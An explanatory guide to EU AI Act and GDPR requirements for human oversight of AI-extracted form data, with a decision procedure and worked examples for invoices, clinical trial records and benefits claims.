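EU law can require human involvement whatever the error rate. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must also enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26(2), the organisation using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires anyone to read every field of a form.

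The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, including education, employment, credit scoring and access to essential services. The list includes assessing who is eligible for a public benefit, but not processing suppliers' invoices.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, and the provider makes that assessment itself. One ground for exemption is that the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The Act's preamble gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which describes form filling well. But a system that profiles people can't use the exemption, and the exemption is harder to defend if the extracted values go straight into a decision about someone's benefits. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, providers that use the exemption must still register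 the system, but with less information than before.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It entered into force three days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

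Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their personal data if it has legal or similarly serious effects for them. Such decisions are allowed, with safeguards, if the person explicitly consents, a contract needs the decision or a law authorises it. The right covers automatically refusing a claim but not extracting a date of birth.

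Lawyers disagree about how much a person has to do before a decision stops being automated. In its *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final decision depended decisively on the automated one, even if a person had formal power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier argue from this that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight rules and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. By the same reasoning, a clerk who corrects three flagged fields has not decided the claim if a program then refuses it.

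It is also unclear what Article 14 requires in practice. A provider might do no more than print a warning about automation bias in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier think the law should require measures that reduce the bias, and that the organisation using the system should share the duty, although the text mentions automation bias only in the provider's obligations. They also expect the rule to be hard to enforce, because it is rarely possible to tell from a single decision that a reviewer relied too much on the machine. Experts might have to examine evidence such as the time stamps on decisions. An organisation's records of review times and catch rates on planted errors would be better evidence than a signed training sheet.

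The GDPR may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position on new data protection rules. The Council must still negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not adopted its own position when The Paypers reported the vote in *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The present Article 22 applies until the two agree.

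### A decision procedure

The order of the steps matters, because the first can make the others irrelevant.

1. Find out whether a law, contract or regulator requires a person to decide the case. If so, that person has to read enough of the form and its evidence to make the decision.
2. List what can go wrong if a form is wrong, which fields could cause it, and whether anyone could undo the harm. The fields that could cause serious harm are the critical ones.
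3. On labelled forms, count those with at least one wrong accepted field. Calculate the upper bound on that share and compare it with a limit set in advance. A limit of 1% takes about 300 forms without a single unseen error.
4. Compare skipping with a full read on the same forms, and weigh the errors that each leaves by their cost.
5. Add the checks for wrong documents, duplicates and contradictions.
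6. Choose one of the policies below, and repeat the test when the model, the schema or the source of documents changes.

| Policy | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Nobody reads the whole form | No accepted field can do serious or lasting harm; the share of faulty forms is within the limit; a full read would save less than it costs; spot checks are running |
| A person always reads the critical fields | A few fields could do most of the harm, and the rest of the form meets the conditions above |
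| A person reads everything | The law requires a person to weigh the whole case; or almost any field could do lasting harm; or there are too few labelled forms to test the alternatives |

Under the first two policies, a reviewer should still read the whole form if it fails a document check, comes from a new source, or has had several fields corrected. An unseen error matters most on forms where a small change in one accepted value would reverse the outcome, such as when an income is just under the limit for a benefit. A program can look for these forms and send them for a full read too.

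Full readers miss errors too, so where the harm is serious, they should enter the critical fields before seeing the model's values.

### Three forms

*An invoice* usually suits the second policy. The critical fields are the payee, the account number, the total and the currency. A program can compare the account number with the one on file and the total with the purchase order, and a person can read the totals that have no order to match. The other fields, such as cost codes and descriptions, can go through unread. If each error in them costs $20, even a perfect check of all 17,000 accepted fields in the batch would cost $4,250 and save at most $3,200. A company can also require a full read of invoices above a certain amount, since these are few and a mistake on one could cost more than a year of checking.

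*A research data form*, such as the record of one patient in a clinical trial, needs more reading. A person should check the main outcome and the patient's eligibility on every form. They should also read the full medical notes for adverse events, because the most likely serious mistake is leaving the field blank when the notes describe a reaction. Nobody needs to review the remaining fields if they meet the trial's error limit. Random mistakes in patients' heights will mostly add noise to an average, but a model that always takes the first of two blood pressure readings could bias the result. The team should therefore check the direction of the errors as well as their number, and compare them between treatment groups. It should also read the first forms from each hospital in full, because each hospital writes notes differently.

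*A benefits claim* needs the third policy, at least before a refusal. The official who decides should read the claim and the evidence, and have the power to overrule the program. The confidence scores can still save time by showing which fields to check first. An agency may want to approve clear claims automatically, where the law allows it. Automatic approval is less risky than automatic refusal, but an error in the recorded income can still leave someone underpaid for months, or with a debt to repay when the agency discovers the error.

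A medical form that guides treatment belongs in the same group. A clinician should check the drugs, doses, allergies and diagnoses against the notes and look for anything the model left out, but nobody needs to read the patient's postcode.
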